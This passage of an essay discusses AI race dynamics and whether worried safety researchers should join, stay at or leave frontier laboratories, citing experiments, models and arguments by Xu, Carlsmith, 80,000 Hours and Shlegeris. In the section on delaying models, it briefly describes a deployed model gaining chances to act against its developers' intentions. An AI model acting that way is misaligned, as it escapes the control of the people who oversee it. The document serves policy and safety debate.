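Competition may push cautious people into behaving like everyone else. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Participants' attitudes to risk did not fully explain their unsafe choices, which also came from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. If laboratories are similar, a company could hire only cautious people and still find them choosing unsafe development once a rival did. But the game was idealized, and its participants did not face a risk of extinction.

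Fear of a larger catastrophe may not slow the race either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the winner gains a large advantage and everyone shares the catastrophe. The players race however large the catastrophe is. One possible explanation is that a laboratory which expects its rival to go ahead will suffer the rival's catastrophe anyway, so the size of the catastrophe gives it little reason to hold back. A researcher who thinks this way could believe the risk of catastrophe is very high and still work as fast as she can.

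The contest itself may therefore matter more than who takes part. In an illustrative calculation in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three racing laboratories pass through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. The contest for leadership accounts for 65% of the extra catastrophe risk from racing if full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and 44% if that chance is 25%. More laboratories make each one race harder, so worried researchers who leave to start their own would intensify the race.

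The same paper concludes that the White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race, because the accord provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, and each laboratory still gains as much as before by going faster. Worried employees are in much the same position as the auditors if their managers let them check a model but not delay it.

Delaying a stronger model can also increase risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of having a model in use. The second danger builds up every month, as people find new ways to misuse the model or it gets more chances to act against its developers' intentions. A delay by itself leaves the first danger unchanged and adds to the second. On these assumptions, worried staff who win a delay reduce the risk only if safety research makes enough progress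 in the extra months.

### Should worried researchers concentrate or spread out?

In *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, Mark Xu argues that more safety researchers should consider Google DeepMind. He thinks DeepMind could plausibly build the smartest models, because it has a lot of talent and Google owns its computers, while Anthropic depends on renting them from companies that might become competitors. He also suspects that too many safety researchers choose Anthropic because its stronger safety culture makes it a more pleasant place to work, even when they could do more good elsewhere.

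One reply to Xu was that the answer depends on whether safety at a laboratory is an "O-ring" or a "Swiss-cheese" process. In an O-ring process, one bad part ruins everything, as when the failure of a rubber O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In a Swiss-cheese process, every safeguard has holes, but an accident happens only if all of them fail at once. The formula in which each worried researcher removes a fifth of the remaining risk describes a Swiss-cheese process. A laboratory that stays dangerous until eight people have fixed eight different things is closer to an O-ring process.

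Others replied that good safety researchers learn from one another, so ten together may achieve more than twice as much as five. Anthropic might also give each of them more computing power. One commenter had spent tens of hours studying both companies' cultures and trying to influence them. He thought Anthropic's safety culture was not yet good enough but might become so, while DeepMind was too large and bureaucratic to fix. He thought the world would benefit from having at least one laboratory above that threshold. This is almost exactly the critical-mass argument, and it fails if the laboratory below the threshold causes the catastrophe.

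DeepMind's defenders answered that published alignment research is useful wherever people do it, and that DeepMind had thought more than Anthropic about international coordination. Published research weakens the case for concentrating researchers in one laboratory, because both laboratories can use it. But publishing a method doesn't make a rival apply it, so each laboratory still needs someone who will insist on using it.

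### Join, stay or leave?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, where he helps design the character of its model Claude. He thinks the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be allowed to impose such a risk. But he thinks the world is probably better off with Anthropic than without it. He says that even if he were wrong about that, he could still be right to work there if his own work did more good than harm.

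Carlsmith lists group-think, reluctance to criticize Anthropic and dependence on a single company among the dangers of concentrating researchers there, and says he is mostly "just biting the bullet". He considers Anthropic a notably better place for him to do this kind of work, though he is unsure whether he could do something more valuable elsewhere. He may be right, but if everyone reasons this way, the most attractive employer will end up with nearly all the worried researchers, even if that is not the safest arrangement. He negotiated the right to write about AI without the company's approval, except when he writes about his work there, so joining has not silenced him. He also describes himself as substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic, so his arrival probably made the staff's opinions more varied.

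80,000 Hours recommends that people who want to reduce the risk consider jobs in safety, governance and information security, and avoid most other jobs unless they trust the company's leaders to be a force for good. It argues that taking a harmful job can make things worse even if someone else would otherwise do it, because a company that chooses one candidate over the next probably expects that person to do the job better. It also warns recruits that their colleagues were selected for believing in the company, and advises them to keep friends elsewhere and be ready to quit.

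A different case for working inside applies to the least careful companies. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) imagines a laboratory that is rushing and has little concern for the danger, but employs ten people who are worried about it. He argues that they could substantially reduce the risk by gathering evidence, doing alignment research and adding safeguards that disrupt the company so little that it has no reason to remove them. This may be optimistic, since most useful safeguards disrupt other people's work, and ten researchers out of a thousand may get less than 1% of the computing power. If he is right, though, worried researchers should be most reluctant to leave the least careful laboratories.

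Staff who remain can also use their influence to make demands. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* urges them to do this while they still have rare skills, and reports that OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities won clarifications and commitments. But a promise about lobbying is a much smaller concession than a delay in training a model.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, urged researchers at the laboratories to ask whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made an agreement between American laboratories more viable, but that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. Evan Hubinger shared much of Coxon's fear but stayed. If laboratories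 have many worried staff but no agreement to slow down, a researcher who leaves and draws public attention may do more good than one who stays, though losing a critic does more harm when a laboratory has only a few left.

Some of these choices make sense only if several people make them together. Suppose the ten researchers are divided evenly and it takes eight to change a laboratory. Moving one or two achieves nothing, while moving three cuts the risk from 36% to 21.6%. None of the three has a reason to go first, but each could promise to move if the other two did. A promise to resign unless the laboratory delays a launch could work the same way.
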